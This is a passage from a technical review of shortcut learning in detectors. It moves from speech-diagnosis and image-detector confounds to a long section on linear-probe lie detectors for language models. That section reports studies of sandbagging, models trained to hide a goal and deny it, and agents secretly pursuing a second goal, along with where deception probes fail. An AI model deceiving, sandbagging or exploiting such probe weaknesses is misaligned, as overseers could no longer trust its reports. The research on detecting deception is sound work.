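| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 22 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 7 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

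The UCLASS result shows that these embeddings carry information about the recording site, and that this information can be recovered from silence alone. The result is not evidence about illness, because UCLASS contains only people who stutter.

The TORGO result resembles the Pitt corpus result, but it rests on three people. Schu and colleagues tested the same collection more thoroughly, leaving out one speaker at a time. Five of their seven methods did much better on the stretches without speech than on speech, and one classified every speaker correctly. But the two methods based on wav2vec 2.0 scored below 61% on both. So there is good evidence that TORGO's background noise reveals the diagnosis, but the evidence conflicts on whether wav2vec 2.0 embeddings capture it.

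MDVR-KCL gave the opposite result. The classifier did no better than guessing on silence and reasonably well on full recordings, as one would hope, but with seven test speakers this is also weak evidence. When Jouaiti and Ma replaced the embeddings with a large set of standard acoustic measures, the score on silence was 0.52, and removing the noise raised it to 0.87. It is hard to see why cleaning would make silence so informative, unless it introduced a new cue or the result is a fluke.

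The two larger clinical collections are also hard to interpret. For DAIC-WOZ, the score was 0.74 on full recordings, on silence alone and on the first second alone. But because most participants aren't depressed, always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.66, so there was little performance to explain. Everyone in NeuroVoz was reportedly recorded with the same equipment under the same conditions, which fits the lower score on silence. With standard acoustic measures, however, silence did almost as well as full recordings (0.71 against 0.72).

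"Silence" may also contain some speech. The program counted a sound as speech only if its confidence was at least 80%, so it could have missed slurred or very quiet words. Patients would produce more of these, so a classifier could detect their illness from speech left in the supposed silence. Liu and colleagues avoided most of this problem on the Pitt corpus by using the timestamps in manual transcripts.

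### Loudness and the position of the microphone

Jouaiti and Ma also used SHAP to find which acoustic measures mattered most for TORGO. The inputs were the 88 eGeMAPS measures, whose meanings were already known. The most important ones described loudness.

A clinician would find that plausible, because dysarthria affects control of the voice's volume. But loudness also depends on the distance to the microphone, the recording level and the background noise. SHAP doesn't show why an input differs between patients and controls, so the finding is equally compatible with an illness and with a more distant microphone.

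Schu and colleagues' measurements have the same ambiguity. In TORGO, controls' speech was on average 2.1 decibels louder than the background, while patients' speech was on average 4.0 decibels quieter than the background. Either a noisier room for the patients or weaker voices in the same room would produce this difference.

Jouaiti and Ma then adjusted all recordings to the same average volume. The F1 score on full recordings hardly changed (from 0.82 to 0.83), but the most important measures were now the variability of a vowel resonance and of one aspect of the spectrum's shape. On silence, the score rose from 0.90 to 0.92. So the classifier did not depend on loudness, and equalizing the volume did not remove the information in the silences. That is unsurprising, because turning up a recording does not change the ratio of voice to background.

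The explanations also changed depending on whether the classifier used full recordings, the first seconds or silence. Jouaiti and Ma take this as a sign that the classifiers don't rely on stable, clinically meaningful properties of speech. These changes are weaker evidence than the silence results, because lists of important features can differ for harmless reasons when the features are correlated.

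The same caution applies to measures that sound more technical. *Transcript-Free Lightweight Detection of Alzheimer's Disease from Spontaneous Speech*, a 2026 paper that uses the Pitt corpus, presents "biomarkers" that are mainly mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). MFCCs summarize the shape of a sound's spectrum, including any background noise. In Schu and colleagues' tests on UA-Speech, a classifier using MFCCs classified 81% of speakers correctly from speech and 100% from the stretches without speech.

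### Real photographs and JPEG files

A detector of generated images can learn to recognize file formats, just as a classifier of recordings can learn to recognize room noise. JPEG files discard fine detail, which leaves faint traces in the image, while PNG files preserve every pixel. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found in *Fake or JPEG?* that common training collections store real photographs as JPEGs and generated images as PNGs. In GenImage, one of the largest, a detector could therefore do well by treating compression as a sign that an image was real.

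They first compressed the generated test images, and detectors began to classify them as real. This was not conclusive, because compression might also have destroyed traces left by the generator. So they ran the same detector on real photographs of faces that had never been compressed. It classified 80% of them as real before compression, 95% after light compression and 100% after strong compression. Real photographs contain no generator traces to destroy, so the compression itself must have caused the change.

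The 80% figure also implies that the detector used cues other than compression, because a detector that relied only on compression would have classified all the uncompressed photographs as generated. One of these cues was probably image size. Each generator produces images of a fixed size, and detectors made more mistakes on real photographs of about the same size as the generated images in their training data.

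Grommelt and colleagues then trained detectors on real and generated images with matching compression and similar sizes. Average accuracy across generators rose from 72% to 83% for one type of network and from 74% to 86% for another, even though the detectors were trained on less than a quarter of the original images. Matching compression alone improved this average only slightly, though it made the detectors much more robust to compression.

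Detectors that don't learn from labelled images are less exposed to this bias, because they never train on the collection and so can't learn that its real images are JPEGs. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested such methods. One passes an image through the compression network of an image generator and measures how much the image changes, since generated images tend to change less. Another adds noise to an image and measures how far its embedding moves. When Zhou and Wang re-encoded 800 real and 700 generated GenImage images as JPEGs of the same quality, AUROC changed by no more than 0.01.

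Re-encoding changed a conclusion about robustness. Before re-encoding, one version of the first method appeared to improve when Zhou and Wang compressed the images heavily, with AUROC rising from 0.740 to 0.762. After re-encoding, the rise was half as large and came almost entirely from one generator. Their correction may also be incomplete, because the real photographs had now been JPEG-compressed twice and the generated images only once. Grommelt and colleagues warn that a second compression leaves its own traces.

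The second method had a different problem, which re-encoding didn't fix. It works only if noise moves the embeddings of real images less than those of generated ones. At one noise level, this wasn't true for images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and AUROC was 0.41. AUROC rose to 0.53 with less noise and fell to 0.15 with more. Real images therefore don't always have more stable embeddings than generated ones.

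### Adding and removing the suspected signal

Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP*, show how to directly test a claim about which signal a detector uses. Their detector is a linear classifier on embeddings from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. For training, they paired each real photograph with an image generated from its caption, so that the real and generated images would have similar content. The detector worked well on compressed and resized images, even though compression and resizing weaken the fine traces that generators leave, so the researchers suspected that it relied on higher-level properties instead.

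To test this, they removed the traces from generated images by shrinking them to a quarter of their size. They also added such traces to real photographs by passing them through part of an image generator, which left them looking the same. They did both for three versions of Stable Diffusion and included an existing detector known to rely on fine traces. The table gives the range of AUROC values:

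| Detector | Unaltered images | Traces removed from generated images | Traces added to real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing detector based on fine traces | 1.00 | 0.42–0.46 | 0.68–0.80 |
| CLIP | 0.87–0.94 | 0.81–0.87 | 0.81–0.94 |
| CLIP, trained also on resized and compressed images | 0.90–0.94 | 0.92–0.96 | 0.84–0.94 |

The existing detector's collapse shows that the alterations did affect the traces, so the small changes in the CLIP detector's results are good evidence that the CLIP detector doesn't depend much on them. It may still use them a little, since the version in the second row lost about 0.07 on average when the traces were gone.

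In the third row, removing the traces slightly improved the results. Only the generated images had been shrunk, so the detector may have benefited from their lower resolution. If so, the test introduced a new confound, which shrinking the real photographs as well would have avoided.

The experiment does not show which features the CLIP detector uses. Cozzolino and colleagues arrive at "higher-level properties" by ruling out one alternative, and they leave identifying the actual features to future work. Their other results suggest that file properties could still matter. Average AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.79 when they took the real training photographs from a collection with uniform image sizes and mostly uniform compression, though that collection was also less varied in content.

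### Can explanations reveal a confound nobody suspected?

Liu and colleagues found their confound by noticing an implausibly high accuracy, and Grommelt and colleagues found theirs by noticing the file formats. Neither group found it by explaining a detector. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help to find such confounds. They trained image classifiers, some of them on X-rays, to rely on a planted signal: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They confirmed the reliance by adding the signal to other images and checking that the predictions changed.

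Heatmaps, which are meant to mark the parts of an image that influenced the prediction, usually highlighted the tag when it was present. But they also tended to highlight it for classifiers that didn't use it. TCAV could detect reliance on the tag or the stripes if the analyst tested for exactly that concept. None of the methods dealt reliably with the blurred background, which, like the hum of a room, has no distinct shape.

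An analyst who doesn't know about the signal may inspect images that don't contain it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows this with a classifier trained on sheep pictures with a red square in the corner. On a test picture without the square, a heatmap highlighted the sheep, because there was no square to highlight.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend such classifiers, on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who saw only the predictions gave the defective classifiers a median rating of 4. Those who saw explanations but hadn't been told about possible spurious signals gave them a 3, so the explanations made participants warier without leading them to reject the classifiers. Among those who had been told, only the group using TCAV rejected them, with a median of 2.

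More recent work is somewhat more encouraging. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, trained five classifiers on recordings in which a planted sound occurred with another sound, such as applause with laughter. They silenced short pieces of each recording to find the moments that most affected the prediction, had six audio-language models describe those moments, and kept descriptions on which at least three agreed. Four of the classifiers had learned to rely on their planted sound, and the procedure correctly identified three of these sounds without any information about them. It raised no false alarm about the fifth classifier.

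The fourth sound was wind, which the procedure described only as "continuous sound". This case is most like the Pitt corpus. A method that looks for important moments is poorly suited to steady noise, because the noise is present at every moment. Bolaños and colleagues reply that someone could identify the sound by listening to the recordings, but that person would have to take a vague description seriously enough to check it.

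For images, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that explanation-based methods were generally better than others at correcting a model's reliance on a confound. But many of the correction methods they tested need to know which images contain the confound. An automated technique for finding those images by grouping similar heatmaps struggled when the features were complex or exceptions to the correlation were rare. Lee and colleagues also consider detecting spurious correlations to still be a significant challenge for interpretability.

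An analyst can also search the detector's mistakes for evidence of a confound, without explaining any of its predictions. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers. It looks at texts that contain a cue, such as a particular word, but whose correct label is not the one that usually goes with it. If the classifier gives these texts the cue's usual label more often than it does texts without the cue, the method then tests the cue with edited texts. For speech, the developers would look for healthy people whose recordings have the background noise typical of patients, and count how often the detector classifies them as ill. They would find almost none in the Pitt corpus, since the detector trained on silences misclassified only about three of 260 recordings. They would have to create them by mixing the noise from patients' recordings into those of controls.

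## Lie detectors: what a "truth" direction follows

Several research groups have built detectors meant to reveal when a language model says something it believes to be false. Most are linear probes on the model's embedding of its own reply, usually at a middle layer. Researchers derive the probe's weights from labelled examples, as they do for other concept directions, and call them a "truth" or "deception" direction. Such a probe takes almost no compute to run and could detect a lie that can't be detected from the text. But calling a direction "truth" depends on the same six premises as calling one "hesitant speech", and recent work gives reasons to doubt each of them.

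### A probe that finds the truth and ranks it last

Suppose researchers ask a model to state a fact, then write the model's reply themselves, sometimes with a true statement and sometimes with a false one. They train a probe to distinguish the true replies from the false ones. Let t be 1 for a true reply and −1 for a false one, and let c be 1 for a reply that complies with the request and −1 for one that doesn't. Here a reply complies exactly when it is true, so t and c are always equal in the training data.

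One dimension of the embedding carries truth with a lot of noise, and another carries compliance with very little:

x₁ = t + noise with a standard deviation of 1

x₂ = c + noise with a standard deviation of 0.2

If the noise in the two dimensions is independent, the best linear rule weights each dimension by the gap between the two groups' averages, divided by the variance of the noise. The gap is 2 in both cases, so the weights are 2/1 and 2/0.04, a ratio of 1 to 25:

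score = x₁ + 25x₂

True replies score 26 on average and false ones −26, with a standard deviation of about 5. The AUROC is 1.00, and it is also 1.00 on held-out data from the same source.

The researchers then test the probe on replies to an instruction to answer falsely, so c = −t. True replies score 1 − 25 = −24 on average and false ones score 24, which gives an AUROC of 0.00. The embedding still encodes truth, and the probe gives it a positive weight. A probe using only x₁ would have had an AUROC of 0.92 on both tests.

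Subtracting averages would have given the two dimensions equal weights. Truth and compliance would then cancel in the second test, giving an AUROC of 0.50. Changing the training data works better. If c = −t in a third of the training examples, a least-squares fit gives weights of 1 to 0.36, and the AUROC on the reversed test rises to 0.82. If c = −t in half of the examples, compliance gets no weight.

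Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, found a similar problem in detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. They trained probes on embeddings of deceptive and honest text, but the probes learned which model wrote a text. The probes caught 89% of sandbagging when the evaluation mixed texts from different models, but only 2% when all the texts came from the same model.

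### Putting true answers in a flat-earther's mouth

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built a large collection of responses in which truth does not always coincide with the things that usually accompany it. They asked three open models, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, 1,486 yes-or-no questions. Each model answered once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, giving 8,916 responses. Five personas come from the real world (such as a flat-earther and an astrologer), five from fiction (such as a wizard from Harry Potter and a Party member from *1984*) and five from history (such as an astronomer who puts the Earth at the centre). The prompts described the persona but did not tell the model how to answer. The collection contains only questions that all three models answered correctly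 as the assistant and falsely as the persona.

Von Klinski and colleagues ran ten probes on these responses: eight earlier ones, a version of one of those that they had adapted to chats, and a new one of their own. The earlier probes differ mainly in their training data. For example, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) trains its probe on the moment a model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it has just lied.

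Most of the earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. But a probe could reach 1.00 on this test just by recognising the prompt, because every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt. So Von Klinski and colleagues also placed the assistant's true answers after the persona prompts. For example, a prompt to be a staunch conspiracy theorist now precedes both the answer that the Moon landing was real and the answer that the government faked it. This removes the prompt as a clue, unlike the silence-only speech tests, which removed the symptom and kept the suspected clue.

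The table gives the AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B. The last three columns are for tests described below.

| Probe | What it contrasts in training | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe | True and false statements, plus questions with an order to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
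| Marks/Bürger Truth | True and false statements outside a chat | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | Characters with a motive to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
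| Zou RepE | Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Cooney and colleagues | Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Cundy DolusChat | True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| MacDiarmid | "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Self-Description | "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

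Under the shared persona prompt, the new probe's score barely changed, but the Goldowsky-Dill RepE probe's score fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and the did-you-lie probe's fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Both scores are below 0.5, which means these two probes ranked more than half of the pairs backwards.

The drop does not seem to come from giving the model words it would not have chosen. As a check, von Klinski and colleagues put both answers under the assistant prompt instead. This also makes one answer foreign to its context, yet the did-you-lie probe scored 0.991. The sentences were the same as before, so the probe's ranking must depend on how a sentence relates to the prompt.

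### Truth against likelihood, persona belief and compliance

To find out what the probes respond to, von Klinski and colleagues wrote three smaller tests, each of which sets truth against one suspect.

A "truth" direction may follow likelihood, because models usually assign higher probability to true answers than to false ones. In the persona collection, the true answer was the more probable one in 83% of pairs when each answer followed its own prompt. The test imitates a quiz in which wrong answers earn points. After 16 rounds, the model always assigns the wrong answer a higher probability.

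For persona belief, the prompt tells the model to play Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and says the reply may agree or disagree with her. For compliance, the model has to give a sum in square brackets. The true answer is in round brackets and the false one is in square brackets.

The compliance test was the hardest. Seven of the nine earlier probes scored 0.17 or less, and another scored 0.393. The ninth scored 0.956, but it ranked answers backwards on two of the other tests, so its high score here doesn't show that it works well. The test compares a reply that has the wrong number with one that has the wrong brackets, and the score shows which error the probe weighs more heavily. A score near zero therefore doesn't mean that a probe is insensitive to truth, as in the example with x₁ and x₂.

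Von Klinski and colleagues argue that such confounds at least partly explain the failures under the persona prompts. For compliance, their figures give little support for this. The Cundy probe has the lowest compliance score of any probe, yet it has the highest score of any earlier probe under the shared persona prompt. Across the nine earlier probes, the two scores correlate at only 0.06. Nine probes are too few to rule out a relation, but obeying a formatting rule may be a poor stand-in for staying in character.

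### How much the new probe's perfect scores prove

The new probe uses the remedy from the worked example. A third of its training data consists of questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, the instruction may be to say "No" to any question, when the right answer is "Yes". The true answer then breaks the instruction and is also unlikely, because the model assigns the false answer more than 99% of the probability.

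Its perfect scores on those two tests therefore partly reflect what its training data targeted, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. The scores do show that the remedy carries over from "always say No" to brackets and quiz points, but the tests don't cover confounds that nobody thought to reverse. The score of 1.000 on persona belief, which the training data did not target, is less impressive than it looks because three earlier probes also reached it.

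The persona result is stronger evidence, since the new probe was not trained on personas. On Llama, though, most of the gain on personas came from reading a different position in the text. The original Marks/Bürger probe reads the last word of a statement and scored 0.607 under the shared persona prompt. Reading the marker that ends the assistant's turn instead raised this to 0.898, but raised the compliance score only from 0.070 to 0.164. Adding the orders to answer falsely to the chat version raised its persona score from 0.885 to 0.975 and its compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000.

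The results for Gemma 4 are more worrying. The did-you-lie probe had an AUROC of 1.000 when each answer followed its own prompt, and it passed the three tests with scores of 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990. Under the shared persona prompt it scored 0.171, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the score must depend on some other property that is opposed to truth in these data. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more undiscovered confounds.

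One possibility is that the direction follows the role the model is playing. A model playing a flat-earther may treat "the Earth is round" as the lie when asked whether it has lied. The test with Nora might not reveal this, because it only gives her opinion, which the model can still contradict.

The same method can also produce a direction that tracks something different in another model. The MacDiarmid probe scored 1.000 for persona belief and 0.046 for compliance on Llama, but 0.001 and 0.970 on Gemma 4. Anyone who builds this direction in a new model therefore needs to test again what it responds to.

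### Whose beliefs count

Whether the did-you-lie probe failed on Gemma 4 depends on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues define lying by the beliefs of the default assistant, which they establish by asking it each question five times without giving it an incentive to lie. An answer that contradicts those beliefs is a lie even if it fits the persona. If the persona's beliefs counted instead, a flat-earther persona that called the Earth round would be lying, and the same probe would score 0.829 instead of 0.171.

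They chose this definition because a user who receives false medical advice is exposed to the same harm whether the model is lying or in character. The definition also yields labels that others can check. The shared harm is a good reason to want a detector of false statements, but a weaker reason to call every such statement a lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that it can be unclear whether a context makes a model lie or changes what it believes.

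*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tried to measure this by using truth probes to score false statements that a historical figure would have accepted, such as, for Darwin, that light travels through an aether. The scores were scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play such figures raised the scores of these statements by only 0.05, and a more thorough kind of character training raised them by 0.12. Fine-tuning that made the model broadly misaligned raised the scores of false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28.

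These results suggest that a model playing a role mostly keeps the assistant's beliefs about the facts, so there would be default beliefs for a probe to detect. But the results come from a truth probe, so we can't use them to establish what truth probes measure. The statements also appeared in the user's turn, so the model was not asserting them. False statements that a figure would have believed scored higher than similar ones the figure would have rejected, so the roles did have some effect.

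In another experiment, the probe's output seemed to depend on the model's persona. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company and deny doing so. The model behaved normally for free users. When the prompt described an enterprise customer, their probe distinguished false denials of a hidden goal from true ones with an AUROC of 0.997. When the prompt described a free user, the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials of the same goal. The researchers suggest that the free-user persona might be said to believe that it has no such goal.

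### Lies and honest replies in the same words

In some datasets, almost any direction can easily look like a lie detector. Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies by language models, includes cases where a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that 125 of Llama 3.3 70B's 139 lies were denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of its 2,000 honest answers. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge therefore gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using the embedding.

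Al Zami and colleagues also scored 1,000 random directions on these data. The middle 95% of the random directions' AUROCs extended up to 0.926, because many directions pick up a difference in wording this large. Their own direction, a model's average embedding in deceptive roles minus its average in honest ones, scored 0.912. That is within the range of chance here, although it would be an excellent result on most datasets.

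They then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. Three directions based on roles scored between 0.71 and 0.72, still within the range for random directions, which now reached 0.733. A direction built to track knowledge scored higher, at 0.793. They built it by writing the same denials after questions that the model could certainly answer and after questions that nobody could, then subtracting one average from the other. On identical replies, it also beat random directions clearly on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where only 34 lies were available.

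Even when every reply is identical, the questions may reveal which replies are lies. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, an account of a lie-detection competition in 2026, describes a test with 120 trivia questions, each followed by the same denial. Half were questions that the suspect model could always answer. Three other language models, which saw only the text, distinguished lies from honest denials with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether another model could answer the question predicted the label better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. So a direction that separates well-known facts from obscure ones could be mistaken for one that tracks what this particular model knows.

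Even a direction that reveals lies need not help produce them. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that being able to detect deception does not guarantee being able to control it.

### Is there one deception direction?

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that deception takes several forms, each of which needs its own probe. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the layer, the facts in the replies, the part of the reply the probe reads, and the pair of instructions that tell the model to be honest or dishonest. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the layer for 2.7%. The instructions' share was almost the same on Llama 3.3 70B. If the wording of a prompt matters this much, two teams that both report "the deception direction" may well be describing different things.

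Across ten datasets, a probe trained with the standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Another set had probes that each targeted one type of deception, and choosing the best of these for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The largest gain was on a dataset where models contradict facts they have learned because someone pressures them. The standard probe scored 0.374 on that dataset, while one trained with instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

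Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results, which would raise the average even if the probes differed only by chance. They call 0.797 a ceiling for that reason. But the chosen probes often made sense, as with the probe for pressure. In experiments on synthetic data, targeted probes also often beat the standard one when the type of deception was known in advance.

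More flexible probes do not seem to solve the problem. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested six kinds of probe, including a quadratic one, on Mistral Small 3.1. On the false denials of knowledge, all six scored between 0.12 and 0.19 at the deeper of two layers. A probe trained on half of that dataset scored 0.95 on the other half. That does not prove that the embeddings encode the lie, because wording alone was enough for a score of 0.916 on Llama's version of the dataset.

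In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception and described the embeddings by their 100 strongest principal components. On reports about insider trading, the full probe scored 0.706, while a probe restricted to a few well-chosen components scored 0.929. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the original probe worked no better than using the full probe, so a large weight was a poor guide to which components carried anything general about deception.

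Yoo and Skapars conclude that a small transferable subspace exists. However, they chose the components separately for each of three test datasets, using labelled examples from that dataset, and only five components were chosen for more than one dataset. Their result is closer to three overlapping sets of components than to one deception direction.

*Rift* (2026) makes the strongest claim for a shared direction. It describes each embedding by its cosine similarity to 48 reference examples, which makes models with different dimensions comparable. A probe trained on Qwen then detected deception in two other model families, and the signal also transferred between ways of eliciting lies and between languages. This transfer shows that the models share a signal, but it can't show that the signal tracks deception, because models trained in similar ways could also share a confound such as compliance.

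### Why a broad detector need not have a single direction

A linear probe can detect many kinds of lie even if the kinds have nothing in common. Suppose there are four kinds, each of which moves the embedding by 4 units along its own dimension, and the noise in every dimension has a standard deviation of 1. A probe for one kind has an AUROC of 0.998 on that kind and 0.50 on the others. A probe that adds up the four dimensions has an AUROC of 0.92 on every kind. Its weights form one direction, but no kind of lie moves the embedding in exactly that direction. This would also explain why specialised probes can beat a general one.

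Types of lie absent from training are therefore a better test, but the evidence from such tests conflicts. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to recognise their own lies. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, and more varied training data did not help. Superficial similarity between two types of lie predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories did.

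Hollinsworth and colleagues had much more success with 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. On SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which an agent secretly pursues a second goal, their probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language-model monitor that read only the agent's actions. Performance kept improving as they added data. On most of the larger models, four probe designs, from averaged linear probes to a small transformer, scored within 0.05 of each other, so the data probably mattered more than the design.

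Several differences between the two studies could explain their disagreement. Hopkins and colleagues trained on about 5,000 examples at a time, and a review changed about a quarter of their original labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues mostly used falsehoods recognisable from the transcript, and estimate that fewer than 1% of their labels are wrong.

Their probes also relied on a follow-up question. After each step, the researchers asked the agent something like whether it had done anything the user hadn't requested, filled in "Yes" or "No" for it, and subtracted one probe score from the other. The subtraction cancels whatever the context adds to both scores. The question also turns many kinds of deception into one, a false answer about one's own conduct. About three quarters of the training transcripts contain follow-up questions too, so the probes may carry over to new settings because they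 detect the model's reaction to being questioned. In tests on models with hidden goals, the probability that the model gave to admitting a falsehood worked about as well as the transformer probe, with median AUROCs of 0.913 and 0.908 respectively.

Seven of those eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, who had trained them to hide information and used their written reasoning to check that they had this information. Earlier probes did worse on such models than on lies that a prompt had asked for. The median balanced accuracy of a standard deception probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52, close to guessing, and that of the did-you-lie probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Hollinsworth and colleagues' transformer probe had an AUROC above 0.90 on five of the eight models.

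Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for such detectors. The first is helping auditors find models that deserve a closer look, which a probe can do even if it responds to something that merely accompanies lying. The second is supporting, with 95% confidence, a statement such as "this model does not believe it has goal G". The second use requires knowing what the probe responds to, and they consider it well out of reach for the methods they tested.

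## An AI-text detector rebuilt from named features

Developers can build a detector from features that already have names, instead of training one and then working out what it responds to. The most successful detector built this way so far identifies AI-written text.

### Several readings of the same feature

In the earlier paper *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) applied ready-made SAEs to Gemma-2-2B and summed each feature's activations over a whole text. For some kinds of text, a threshold on one feature was enough to tell human from AI writing. Features 3608 and 4645 worked across many topics and for most newer generators, but did worse than chance on older ones such as Flan and T0.

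They interpreted these features in two ways. They read the texts with the highest values, and they also pushed the model's embeddings along a feature's decoder direction while it was writing and had GPT-4o describe the change. They compared the results with labels from a public catalogue of SAE features:

| Feature | Texts with the highest values | Effect on the model's writing | Catalogue label |
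|---|---|---|---|
| 3608 | Out-of-place numbers, brackets and scientific words | Longer, more complex sentences | Mathematical expressions |
| 4645 | Long, lively stories without a clear point | More assertive claims | Keywords on diabetes |

These readings can all be partly right, because what activates a feature may not resemble its effect on the model's writing. But someone accused of using AI would get a very different reason from each column, and the table doesn't show which one to trust.

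### Building the detector

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, which Dugan, McDougall and colleagues published in October 2026, adds a test that each description must pass. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Fine-tune Gemma-2-2B to detect AI text, using 610,767 texts by people and about 40 language models. The texts come from COLING, a collection made for a research competition.
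2. Fit SAEs to the model's embeddings at four layers, with 16,384 features per layer.
3. Have a language model describe each feature in at most 20 words. Then give it the description and 50 test passages, and have it guess how strongly the feature responds to each.
4. Discard every feature for which the rank correlation between guesses and true activations is below 0.7.
5. Record each remaining feature's strongest activation anywhere in a text, and train an L1-penalised logistic regression on these values.

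The classifier's score is the sum of its features' contributions and a constant, so readers can see directly which features it uses. Dugan and colleagues set the penalty so that a typical text would have 30 to 100 contributing features, few enough for a person to read through.

The 0.7 threshold is fairly lenient, since a correlation of 0.7 accounts for only about half of the variation in ranks (0.7² = 0.49). They also report results for 0.85.

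### Accuracy on unfamiliar text

Dugan and colleagues used SAEs on the fine-tuned detector and also built two versions from the original Gemma-2-2B, which had not been trained to detect AI text. One version used ready-made SAEs, and the other used SAEs trained further on Gemma's embeddings of the COLING texts, without the labels. The table gives F1 scores in per cent. RAID is a separate benchmark.

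| Classifier | COLING, same sources as training | COLING, first new test set | COLING, second new test set | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned neural detector | 98.0 | 86.8 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Named features of the fine-tuned detector | 96.8 | 84.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
| Named features of the original model, ready-made SAEs | 89.4 | 88.6 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
| Named features of the original model, adapted SAEs | 91.0 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
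| Counts of grammatical features | 77.9 | 73.1 | 72.0 | 73.5 |

The version with adapted SAEs beat the neural detector by 7 and 17 points on the two new COLING test sets, so a detector built from describable features doesn't have to be less accurate than an opaque one. But a version using features from the fine-tuned detector scored almost as badly on these sets as the detector itself. Fine-tuning had adapted the detector's embeddings to the training sources, and naming the features in those embeddings didn't reverse the adaptation.

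Whether the named features caused the improvement is less clear. The winning version differs from the neural detector both in using named features and in leaving the language model unchanged. A linear classifier trained on the unchanged model's ordinary embeddings would separate these two explanations. Kuznetsov and colleagues made a similar comparison, and SAE features did better than ordinary embeddings. However, they summed the SAE features over each text but averaged the embeddings. A sum grows with text length, and some generators in COLING produce much shorter texts than others, so length may have helped the SAE features.

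Discarding badly described features lowered F1 on the second new test set from 88.9 to 80.9 with ready-made SAEs, but F1 stayed at 92.2 with adapted SAEs.

The test set is also only relatively unfamiliar. Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that it shares some sources with the training set, since both contain Wikipedia articles and abstracts from scientific papers.

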